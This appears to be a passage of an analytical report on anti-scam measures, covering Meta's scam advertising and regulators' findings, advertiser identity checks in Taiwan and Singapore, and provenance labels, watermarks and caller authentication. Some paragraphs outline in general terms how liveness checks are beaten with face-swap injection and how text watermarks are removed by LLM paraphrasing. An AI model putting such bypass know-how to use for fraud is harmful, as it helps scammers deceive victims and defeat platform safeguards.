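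Outsiders can search Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on its platforms, but Meta has learned to prepare for these searches. In Japan, staff repeated the searches that users most often made to find fraudulent advertisements and deleted those they found. By the end, they had gone four days without finding any. Stone said this was not misleading because the advertisements also disappeared from Meta's platforms. That is a benefit, but the searches no longer give a fair sample of the advertisements that people see. Staff later built lists of likely search terms for other countries.

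Even so, Rhode Island alleged in a lawsuit filed in October 2026 that scam advertisements are still easy to find in the library. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state based its complaint partly on the leaked documents. Such cases could make fuller records public.

#### Reports under European law

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires companies to publish regular reports on moderation. These must include the number of items removed and the error rate of automated systems, according to the European Commission. Meta's (2025) report for Facebook lists 1,965 orders from national authorities to act against illegal content, including 407 about fraud and scams and 176 about account impersonation. These orders cover only a tiny part of the problem, because the authorities see only what people bring to them.

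The European Commission says a common template now makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms take on scams and fraud. But as with Meta's count of removals, a platform may report many decisions because it has many scams or because it is good at finding them.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) draws on evidence that the public cannot see, including Meta's answers to formal requests. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that millions of scam advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. These findings are hard to reconcile with a 58 percent fall in user reports, although the findings and the reports cover different places and periods. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings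 and said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The findings are not final, and Meta can still reply.

### Comparisons with other platforms

Meta's failures may look unusual partly because no comparable set of documents from Google or TikTok has become public. But an internal Meta review of forums where fraudsters discuss their trade concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that TikTok was stricter and that Google required thorough identity checks.

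Public counts of removed advertisements do not settle which platform handles scams better, because the totals depend on how many scams people submit and on how each company counts copies. One advertisement in Rhode Island's complaint, for a supposed cure for Alzheimer's disease, ran in more than 2,000 versions. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* compares the 134 million scam advertisements that Meta had removed by November 2025 with the 415 million that Google removed in 2024, and takes this as a sign that Meta does worse. Google also says it blocks over 99 percent of violating advertisements before they run, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*, but it can calculate that share only from the violations it knows about.

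Consumer groups have tested all three companies in the same way. Between December 2025 and March 2026, groups in 13 countries reported 893 advertisements they considered fraudulent, according to *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026) by BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer organisations.

| Platform | Advertisements reported | Removed after the report | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 503 | 29% | Rejected 43% of the reports and ignored 18% |
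| TikTok | 360 | 21% | Said that 37% were already gone before it could review them |
| Google | 30 | 60% | Not broken down here |

Google's result is based on only 30 advertisements, of which it removed 18. If those 30 were a random sample, its true removal rate could be from about 40 to 77 percent, which is still above Meta's. If TikTok's own checks had removed the advertisements it called already gone, 58 percent of the advertisements reported to it came down, about twice Meta's share.

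The groups chose which advertisements to report, and may have found more obvious scams on one platform than on another. The test measured only how the companies handled reports from organisations that know the law and keep records. Meta's 43 percent does not show that it has improved since 2023, because its staff were then counting reports from ordinary users about private messages. Meta and Google rejected the complaint that followed the test.

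## Identity checks on accounts and advertisers

Removing a scam advertisement does little lasting good if the advertiser can open a new account the same day. In 2025, a customer could buy most advertisements on Meta's platforms with an ordinary user account, according to Reuters. Opening one required an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Meta did not check. A stricter identity check ties the account to a person or firm, so a platform that bans one account can also block the next one they try to open.

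### What each check establishes

The most common check is a code that the platform sends to a phone number or email address. Entering the code proves only that someone could read messages sent there at that moment. Email addresses are free, and phone numbers are easy to get in bulk. The Singapore Police Force shut down more than 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in the first half of 2026, according to its *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Since February, subscribers there have been limited to ten monthly-contract SIM cards each. This stops one person from buying hundreds, but a gang can still buy them under many names.

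In a document check, the user submits a photograph of a passport or identity card. Software reads the text, looks for signs of forgery and compares the name with the account's. Facebook has required identity documents for political advertisements in the United States since 2018, because Russian advertisers had posed as Americans during the 2016 election, some of them paying in rubles. Forgery has since become easier, and the Poipet scam network used ChatGPT to make fake passports. Comparing the details with government records exposes an invented passport, which has no matching record, but not a genuine one that the scammer has stolen or bought.

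Many services ask users for a selfie. Software compares the user's face with the photograph on an identity document, or with the profile pictures on a dating app, and accepts the user if the similarity score is above a threshold. A stolen photograph would also match, so a liveness test checks that a living person is in front of the camera. Some tests ask the user to blink or turn their head. Others look for signs of a fake, such as the glare of a screen or a face without depth.

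Attackers can get past a liveness test in two ways. In a presentation attack, they hold something up to the camera, such as a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, they feed a video directly into the app in place of the camera feed. A live face swap works well for injection because it copies the operator's movements, including a head turn when the app requests one. The app can try to confirm that the video came from the phone's own camera, but the attacker controls the phone and may be able to interfere with that check.

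Hong Kong police said in 2024 that fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and open 54 bank accounts, and had fooled facial recognition at least 20 times with deepfakes of the people on the cards. The police did not say how many attempts had failed, so the success rate cannot be calculated from this case.

A selfie check on a dating app can expose a romance-baiting scammer, because a man posing as a woman will not match her photographs. Tinder's version also looks for the same face on several accounts. The company said in October 2025 that the check had reduced users' exposure to "bad actors" by 60 percent and reports of them by 40 percent. These are the company's own figures, and "bad actors" is a broad term. An operation that employs a real model can still pass, though the search for repeated faces limits how many accounts she can open.

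To verify a company, a platform can look up its registration number and ask for proof that the applicant represents it. A register entry shows only that someone filed the forms, so a scammer can set up a shell company and pass the check with genuine documents. Experts told Chee (2026) that scammers can also pose as a company's staff to people who respond to its real advertisements.

A licence is better evidence than registration because a regulator has examined the firm. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* (2026) requires platforms to block advertisements for financial services unless the advertiser has a licence or a licensed firm's authorisation. Some scammers may already be avoiding this rule by offering free investment tips, which may not count as a financial service. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police saw advertisements for such tips that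 impersonated a university and a trading app and led to WhatsApp groups with fake mentors.

### Verified accounts in the wrong hands

Scammers can get around a strong identity check by using other people's accounts or credentials, as they did in Singapore. From July 2024, the online marketplace Carousell used government records to verify sellers it considered high-risk. Scammers then increasingly worked from verified accounts, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enhanced Verification Measures by Carousell Under the E-Commerce Code* (2025). They tricked sellers into revealing their login details, paid users to hand over verified accounts, or verified new accounts with stolen or purchased credentials for Singpass, the government-run digital identity.

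Carousell promised that by the end of January 2026 it would offer logins by fingerprint, face or passkey (a key stored on the device, which the user cannot type into a fake website). By the same date, it would also suspend accounts that users had handed over and stop the Singpass credentials behind any suspended scam account from verifying another.

The main advantage of a strong identity check is that a platform can bar the credential behind a banned account. If a scam operation loses 200 accounts a year to bans, it can replace them with 200 new email addresses on a platform that only confirms email. On a platform that requires Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity, it needs 200 residents who are careless or willing to sell their identity, and the police know all their names. Singapore has proposed new offences for misusing online accounts.

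Scammers can also hijack an account after its owner has passed the check. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police recorded 391 cases in which scammers used a hijacked WhatsApp account to ask the owner's contacts for money. Platforms can respond with further checks. Singapore's code requires the account holder's consent before a login from a new device, and extra verification after suspicious behaviour. The fake talent contest that Meta described gets round the consent rule by tricking the owner into approving the scammer's device.

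Advertisers can also rent accounts. Two of the agency accounts in Horwitz's test displayed the names of units of Chinese agencies that are Meta partners, according to the article republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. Verifying those agencies would not have provided any information about Horwitz, who gave the resellers his real name and paid in cryptocurrency. Someone using the official WhatsApp account of one reseller, Bluefocus, later offered him $500 to help create fake American accounts. A Bluefocus representative told Reuters that the company does not run banned advertisements.

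Even with these accounts, Meta's system did not let Horwitz advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, where the law requires advertiser verification. He did not try to pass the check there, so the test does not show how hard that would have been.

Singapore's new code addresses rented accounts by defining an advertiser as anyone who creates, pays for or places an advertisement, including agencies and other intermediaries. Platforms must check advertisers against government records before publishing their advertisements. They have until 31 January 2027 to comply (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*). A platform may still have to rely on an agency to name its client truthfully.

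### Matching the faces of public figures

A verified advertiser can still run a fake video of a prime minister, so some platforms also check the faces in advertisements. Software converts each face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from genuine photographs of public figures. News reports and real campaigns use the same faces, so a match does not prove fraud. The platform must also examine who placed the advertisement and where its link leads.

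In September 2025, Singapore ordered Meta to act against a rising number of Facebook scams impersonating key government office holders (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act*, 2025). Police then saw fewer scams impersonating the officials covered by the order, but scammers switched to impersonating people it did not cover. A second order in January 2026 extended the protection to other office holders and people at high risk of impersonation, and required facial recognition for notable Facebook users by the end of June (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act*, 2026).

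The ministry gave no figures for either the decrease or the switch. Government impersonation cases in Singapore fell by 23 percent in the first half of 2026, but these scams mainly use phone and WhatsApp calls, which face matching on Facebook does not cover.

### Mandatory verification in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan and Singapore come closest to a natural experiment, because Meta verified advertisers there while leaving many unverified elsewhere. In Taiwan, a 2023 law covered only advertisers of financial products. Regulators were dissatisfied with Meta's response and then required platforms to verify every advertiser. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines, which they understood could be $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan.

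The results vary enormously with who measured them and how:

| What was counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisements in both places, Meta's tests | Immediately after verification | Down by up to 29% |
| Investment scam advertisements detected by Taiwan's government | Peak week of 2024 to June 2026 | Down 99% |
| Impersonation advertisements detected by Taiwan's government | Peak week of 2024 to June 2026 | Down 98% |
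| Singapore police reports of scams from Facebook advertisements, selected advertisers verified | June to December 2024 | Up 12% |
| E-commerce scams on Facebook Marketplace in Singapore, selected sellers verified | May to November 2024 | Down 55% |
| E-commerce scams on Carousell, selected sellers verified | June to December 2024 | Down 11% |

*United Against Fraud* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that detected investment scam advertisements in Taiwan fell from 77,484 in the worst week of 2024 to an average of about 388 a week in June 2026, and impersonation advertisements from 38,139 to about 670.

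Measuring from the worst week exaggerates the fall only slightly. Even if a typical week in 2024 had only a tenth as many investment scam advertisements as the worst one, the fall would still be 95 percent, so the gap between 29 and 99 percent must have other causes.

Besides verifying advertisers, Taiwan scans advertisements with its own AI system, runs a website where the public reports fraud, and tells platforms what to remove. By July 2026, the public had submitted 1.1 million reports, and officials had confirmed 542,082 of them. If verification alone cut investment scam advertisements by 29 percent, the other measures would have had to remove more than 99 percent of the rest to produce the full decline, so verification would account for only a small part of the decline.

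The government's count also includes only what its scans detect. The Ministry of Digital Affairs passes known fraud patterns to the platforms, which use them as training data and detection rules. Platforms are therefore best prepared to remove advertisements that fit those patterns, and a scammer who finds a new pattern may escape both the scans and the platforms. The scans were finding about 4,600 advertisements a month in June 2026, while the reporting website has led to an average of more than 20,000 removal notices a month since September 2024. Those notices cover a longer period and include other kinds of content, but the difference suggests that the scans miss a good deal.

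Meta's 29 percent figure is the largest effect the company found, and it covers only the immediate result, before scammers had time to obtain identities or give up. The Taiwanese rules also require platforms to disclose who placed and paid for each advertisement, and Meta did not always do so. According to TVBS, 1,686 of the 1,763 cases in one batch that authorities reported lacked proper disclosure. Such rules might work better if platforms applied them fully.

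Singapore's pilot is a weaker test of verification, because Meta and Carousell checked only selected users, and nobody compared them with a similar group left unchecked. The 12 percent increase for advertisements is especially hard to interpret. Meta verified only advertisers who paid, while the police figures also included unpaid posts, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Assessment of Carousell’s and Meta’s Enhanced Verification Measures* (2025). Verification could have pushed scammers from paid advertisements to free posts on Facebook Pages, where the ministry noticed many scams.

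On Carousell, the pilot had mixed results over a longer period. Between April and June 2025, reported e-commerce scams were 9 percent higher than a year earlier (513 compared with 470), but scams of all kinds fell from 1,125 to 720 because other types fell by about two-thirds. In the first half of 2026, Carousell was the only designated platform where scam cases rose, by 17 percent. A craze for Pokémon cards may explain part of that rise. Scams involving the cards more than doubled and accounted for about half of the national rise in e-commerce scams.

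Meta planned to verify all Facebook advertisers in Singapore by the end of June 2025. Scam cases on Facebook in the first half of 2026 were 35.9 percent lower than a year earlier. Cases on TikTok, which has until 2027 to meet the new verification rule, fell by 16.2 percent. If Facebook's cases would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion as TikTok's, something reduced them by a further 24 percent, close to Meta's own estimate of the effect of verification. But cases on Instagram, which shares Facebook's advertising system, fell by only 10.3 percent, and cases that began with phone calls fell by 49.1 percent although no advertiser check applied to them, so the similarity to Meta's estimate may be a coincidence.

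### Where the blocked advertisements went

Advertisers on Meta can target several countries at once. Suppose a scammer spends $900 a day on an advertisement that runs equally in Taiwan, Malaysia and Australia. When Taiwan requires verification, Meta's system stops showing the advertisement there and automatically spends the same $900 in the other two countries, $450 in each. If views cost less in those countries, the advertisement may reach more people than before.

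Meta's staff saw scam advertising move to other countries when one country required verification. They wrote in a March 2025 document that revenue from blocked advertisements in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and added, "This would go for harm as well." In another analysis, they concluded that scammers who needed verification in only one country would shift the harm elsewhere. Meta therefore kept much of the revenue that verification in one country would otherwise have cost it.

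The documents do not show what share of the harm moved. It could be smaller than the share of revenue that moved, for example if an advertisement in Mandarin persuades fewer people in its new markets. Displacement also complicates comparisons between countries. A researcher who compared Taiwan with Malaysia would overestimate the benefit of verification, because the advertisements that moved to Malaysia would count as evidence that it worked.

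Scammers can also change channels within a country. Meta has warned that fraud groups in Taiwan are moving to private messages, where they pose as acquaintances (Yang, 2025, *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan*). Advertiser checks have no effect on these messages.

Rerouting becomes less useful to scammers as more countries require verification. Meta extended its checks to securities advertisements in India and to campaigns in Thailand during 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*. In August 2026, it announced checks in Poland after a request for a €250 million fine, according to iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot* (2026). In December 2026, the European Commission named advertiser verification as one way for Meta to address the Commission's preliminary findings. EU-wide verification would remove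 far more alternative markets than Taiwan's rule did, though scammers could still turn to countries with weaker regulators.

### The cost of checking every advertiser

Meta's staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce, and that blocking unverified advertisers could eventually cost up to 4.8 percent of total revenue, which would be $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted a price of at least $20 each. At that price, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate probably includes much more than the checks.

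Verified advertisers brought in 55 percent of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024. If the other 45 percent came from unverified advertisers, a loss of 4.8 percent of revenue means that staff expected Meta to keep about nine-tenths of the revenue from those advertisers after verification.

The same estimate also implies that many bad advertisers would survive verification. Meta's staff had put revenue from scams and other banned advertising at 10.1 percent of the total. Even if every dollar lost to verification came from banned advertising, more than half of that revenue would remain. In the company's Taiwanese data, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, so a substantial amount still came from advertisers who had passed the check.

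Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, had a point when he told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools, but that does not justify leaving it out. Meta's staff wrote in November 2024 that verification policies were commonly understood to reduce the risk of scams. Meta nevertheless accepted universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Staff planned to announce a voluntary commitment in the first half of 2025, then postponed and cancelled it.

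Meta (2026) aims for verified advertisers to bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 percent in March. It says verification will cover the highest-risk categories and the rest of the revenue will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

Meta aims for verified advertisers to account for 90 percent of its revenue, whereas Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers. These measures can differ widely because a few large companies can account for most of a platform's revenue, while scammers tend to use many small, short-lived accounts. In November 2026, a Meta policy director said half of the company's advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026), although the figure may not be worldwide. Based on 2024 revenue, the 10 percent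 that Meta's target leaves unverified would be about $16 billion, as much as staff estimated for all banned advertising that year. The target will therefore reduce scams only if Meta is good at deciding which advertisers are low-risk.

### Paid badges

Some platforms sell verification to users. In November 2022, Twitter, now X, began selling its blue check mark for $8 a month. Until then, the mark meant that staff had confirmed who was behind an account. Within days, someone with a paid badge posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the badge misled users about which accounts were genuine.

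Meta's paid badges involve an identity check, but charging for them creates a conflict of interest. Its business programme costs up to $349.99 a month and includes customer support and protection against impersonation. Managers feared that free verification for all advertisers would reduce this income.

In July 2026, Facebook introduced a free badge for ordinary users who pass a facial-recognition check, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Free Anti-Fraud Badge* (2026). In *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, written for the British campaign group Clean Up the Internet, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) argued that the badge shows platforms can offer free verification but still falls short of what users need. They said Ofcom, the British communications regulator, should set standards for how robust such schemes must be.

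An optional badge is useful only if many honest people have one and few scammers do. Suppose 1 in 100 strangers who write to a user is a scammer, and that 5 percent of scammers obtain a badge. If 60 percent of honest strangers have one, a message without a badge comes from a scammer about 2.3 percent of the time, and a message with a badge comes from one less than 0.1 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of honest strangers have a badge, both figures are 1 percent. The badge then doesn't help users identify scammers, and it may do harm because people trust it.

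### Identity wallets and proof of personhood

A digital identity wallet is an app that holds credentials signed by a government or another trusted issuer. A platform can verify the signature, which a forger cannot produce without the issuer's secret key. The user can often share a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing a name. EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens such a wallet by the end of 2026.

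A digital identity wallet would make forged documents useless, but Singapore's trouble with Singpass suggests that scammers could still use other people's genuine credentials. The signature proves that a credential is genuine but not that its owner is using it, so a scam compound could buy or rent wallets along with the phones that hold them.

Proof of personhood aims to show that each account belongs to a different human being without identifying that person. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, photographs people's irises and gives each person one credential. When a user opens an account, a cryptographic proof can show the platform that the user holds a valid credential and has not already used it there. Two platforms cannot compare these proofs to tell that they share a user.

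Requiring a separate human credential for each account would limit operations that run many accounts with few people. If an outside party had checked its accounts, the studio that filled its dating apps with more than 4,700 AI personas would have needed a human credential for each one. But the studio owned the apps and had no reason to check its own personas. On an independent platform, it could have tried to rent credentials from thousands of people.

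Proof of personhood does much less against a compound full of workers. Each of the roughly 260 chat workers in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described could obtain a credential. Limiting each worker to one account would force them to build a new reputation with every persona, but would not stop them from lying.

### Privacy, anonymity and people without documents

A platform that collects identity documents becomes a target for thieves. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord said that attackers who had breached an outside contractor might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of them submitted to prove age. Stolen documents can help scammers pass checks on other services. Platforms can reduce this risk by deleting documents after the check, or by accepting a signed confirmation from a digital identity wallet instead of the document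 itself. Face scans are more sensitive because a person can replace a passport but not a face. Authorities in Kenya in 2023 and Spain in 2024 ordered World to stop collecting iris scans over such concerns.

Identity checks also threaten people who have good reasons to hide their names, such as dissidents or someone escaping a violent partner. Even if a platform doesn't display a user's name, a court, a government or a thief may obtain it. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. Its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that illegal posts had not fallen noticeably and that users had moved to foreign websites. The rule targeted abusive comments, not fraud, but activity shifted elsewhere, as it did with Taiwan's advertiser checks.

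Some people cannot pass an identity check because they have no official proof of identity, a group the World Bank has estimated at roughly 800 million. Others have a document that a platform's software doesn't recognise, or a face that has changed since the photograph was taken. If a platform with three billion users required a selfie check that wrongly rejected 1 percent of them, 30 million people would have to appeal or leave. Stricter liveness tests stop more fakes but generally reject more real people too.

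Identity checks are much less of a burden for advertisers than for ordinary users. There are far fewer advertisers, they already give the platform payment details, and they are asking to show a message to strangers. Publishing their names, as Taiwan requires, can still expose an opposition group or a charity that works under a hostile government. A platform could verify such advertisers privately, but the public would then be less able to spot a fraud the platform had missed.

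## Provenance labels and sender authentication in use

Provenance applies to the message, image, call or video itself, unlike identity checks, which apply to the person who opens an account. Companies establish it mainly by attaching signed metadata to a file, hiding a watermark in the content, or authenticating the number or name that a call or text displays.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date and camera model. Ordinary metadata is easy to edit. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft, publishes a standard meant to make such edits detectable.

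According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, when a phone that follows the standard takes a photograph, it lists statements about the picture, such as the camera model. It also computes a hash, a short number that would change if anyone altered the image data. It then signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds, and stores the signed package in the image file. When someone uses an AI image generator, its software signs the file and can include a statement that AI made the picture.

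A viewer's software then recomputes the hash, compares it with the stored one, and checks the signature against the signer's certificate. It also checks that an issuer on C2PA's trust list granted that certificate. If everything matches, the viewer knows which product signed the file and that the image has not changed since. A scammer who photographs a fake bank statement on a screen would still get a valid camera signature. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note that valid provenance does not prove that the content is true, and that trust in the provenance depends on trust in the signer.

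The checks are also less reliable than described in the C2PA standard, as Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025, after a photographer showed how to make the camera sign an AI image. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool rejected it. The researchers also changed the date on one signed picture and the GPS location on another without triggering a warning. Under the C2PA specification, a photograph's signed package should remain valid indefinitely, but an image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file was unchanged.

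Scammers rarely need to forge a signature, because removing one is easier. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the signed provenance data, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels.

### Watermarks in images, audio and text

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Watermarking software changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. Google adds its SynthID watermark after an image is generated, so it works with any image model, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). Other methods build the pattern into the random noise from which a model generates a picture. OpenAI puts both SynthID and C2PA metadata in its images because the watermark lasts longer and the metadata holds more detail.

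Many watermarks survive ordinary AI editing. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight research methods, though not SynthID. They used five AI editors to make changes such as swapping an object or altering the style, and set most detectors to flag about 1 percent of unmarked images. Detectors still found the watermark in at least 98.6 percent of edited images for seven of the methods, but in only 63 to 80 percent for the eighth, Tree-Ring. Five edits in a row cut Tree-Ring's detection rate from 98 to 6 percent. When a single edit was followed by blurring, compression or similar damage, detection rates were 80 to nearly 100 percent for the other methods and 36 to 47 percent for Tree-Ring.

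Nobody in that test was trying to remove the watermark. Young and colleagues cite attacks that removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of image or audio quality, and they expect skilled attackers to defeat even the best watermarks.

Cloned voices are harder to mark. Neural codecs compress speech into a compact code, from which an AI model regenerates the voice. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, report that existing watermarks added to finished recordings fail under these codecs and under noise removal, both routine when people store or send audio. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, got promising results by training a watermark against two such codecs. The watermark also resisted codecs not used in training.

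Text has no pixels to alter, so an LLM has to carry the mark in its choice of words. In a 2023 design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words afresh at every step, and the LLM favours the green ones. Software with the key counts the green words *g* in a text of *T* words and computes

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The result is the surplus of green words, measured in standard deviations.

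Suppose γ is 0.5 and the LLM picks green words 75 percent of the time. A 400-word text contains about 300 green words, so z is 10, which practically never happens by chance. A 16-word chat message contains about 12, so z is only 2, and a person writing without AI would use 12 or more green words about 4 percent of the time. A month of messages would add up to strong evidence, but only for someone who had the key and the whole chat.

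A text watermark would survive the copying and pasting that scam workers described, because it consists of the words themselves, but a worker could remove it by having another LLM paraphrase the message. AI companies also have a commercial reason to hesitate to watermark text. In a survey cited in *AI Watermarking* (2026), 30 percent of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output. But European law now covers AI-generated text, and Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

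### How often platforms keep and show the marks

Platforms can label only what AI tools have marked, and many tools did not mark anything until recently. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in 38 percent and visible deepfake labels in 8 percent. In September 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found machine-readable marks in 15 of 17 files from ten popular tools. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tools, but marking has probably become more common.

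Auditors test the platforms by posting AI content and recording whether a label appears. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms for an audit published in October 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33 percent). Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files in September.

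| Platform | Labelled, Indicator (March 2026) | Labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Instagram's rise is too large to be due to chance, but the two audits used different tools, and Indicator found that the upload device also affected the result. Labelling is also inconsistent from month to month. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, reports that YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content in Indicator's March audit, but YouTube missed the single OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded in September.

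These uploads were easy cases, because nobody had removed the marks beforehand. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 by hand. Of the deepfakes they identified, 43 came from searches for risky topics such as war and elections, and 14 of these (33 percent) had a platform label. If the 43 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 20 and 48 percent. It may be lower still, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI and so probably missed the best fakes. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

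Platforms also remove marks that could help the next viewer. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) found the same on X. Of 200 OpenAI images posted there, none still had C2PA metadata, but 36 (18 percent) had a SynthID watermark. That share understates how well SynthID survives, because OpenAI only began adding it in April 2026 and many of the images were older. The check did not flag any of 200 real photographs.

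None of these audits tested advertisements or private messages, so they provide only indirect evidence about scams.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required people and firms that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes visibly. Providers of generative AI must also mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. According to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026), systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply, so the marking duty now applies to both old and new systems. The same article of the Act requires chatbot makers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

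Large platforms have a looser obligation under the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent deepfake labels as one way to reduce serious risks but does not require them.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after legislators postponed it from January. The act's first duties fall on companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). These companies must put a hidden disclosure in AI content, let users add a visible one, and offer a public detection tool. The duties cover images, video and audio but not text, according to TechInformed, so they do not apply to most of what a romance-baiting scammer sends. Violations can cost $5,000 each, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026), but private individuals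 cannot sue.

From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and show users when it reliably indicates AI use. That would end much of the stripping of provenance data that the audits found. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recording devices must let users add provenance data.

Compliance started slowly. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detection tools from 13 companies that seemed to meet California's user threshold. Seven had no dedicated public tool. Only one of the existing tools recognised every image from its own company's generator.

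### Signed calls and registered text senders

Authentication has been compulsory for longer on phone networks. For decades, a caller could display almost any number, because the networks passed on whatever the caller's equipment supplied. A 2019 law required large American phone companies to start signing calls by the end of June 2021, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's company signs a short record of the calling number, the dialled number and the time, and the recipient's company checks the signature.

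The signature also includes a grade. A call gets an A if the company knows the customer and their right to use the number, a B if it knows only the customer, and a C if it knows only where the call entered its network. An A does not mean the caller is honest, since a scammer can rent a number legitimately. Many calls also arrive unsigned, because the signature cannot pass through older parts of the phone network.

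The number of automated calls did not fall after signing began. YouMail, a call-blocking app company, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion in 2021, 55 billion in 2023 and 53 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, possibly because of better blocking, fewer fake numbers or people no longer bothering to complain. Reported losses to scams that began with a text message reached $470 million in 2024, five times as much as in 2020. Scammers may have moved from calls to texts, although texts could have become more profitable for other reasons.

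Singapore has tried to stop scammers from using other organisations' names in text messages. A text can show a sender name, such as "OCBC", a large bank, instead of a number, and phones group messages with the same name in one thread. In December 2021, scammers sent fake warnings under OCBC's name that appeared among the bank's genuine texts, and about 790 customers lost S$13.7 million. The government opened a voluntary registry of sender names in March 2022. Since the end of January 2023, organisations have had to register their sender names, and phone networks have replaced unregistered names with "Likely-SCAM".

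Singapore's telecoms regulator reported a 64 percent fall in scams by text message between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The comparison starts during the attack on OCBC's customers, so some of that fall would have happened anyway. Still, a registry should work well against faked sender names, because a scammer can no longer simply type in a bank's name.

Total scam cases recorded by police kept growing, from about 24,000 in 2021 to 51,500 in 2024, before falling in 2025. Cases on Telegram, which the registry does not cover, nearly doubled in 2024. Most of this growth probably did not come from scammers displaced by the registry, since job and e-commerce scams seldom depended on a fake sender name. There is clearer evidence that some scammers moved to nearby channels. In November 2025, Singapore ordered Apple and Google to stop people from imitating government sender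 names on iMessage and Google Messages, whose messages appear in the same apps as ordinary texts but bypass the registry.

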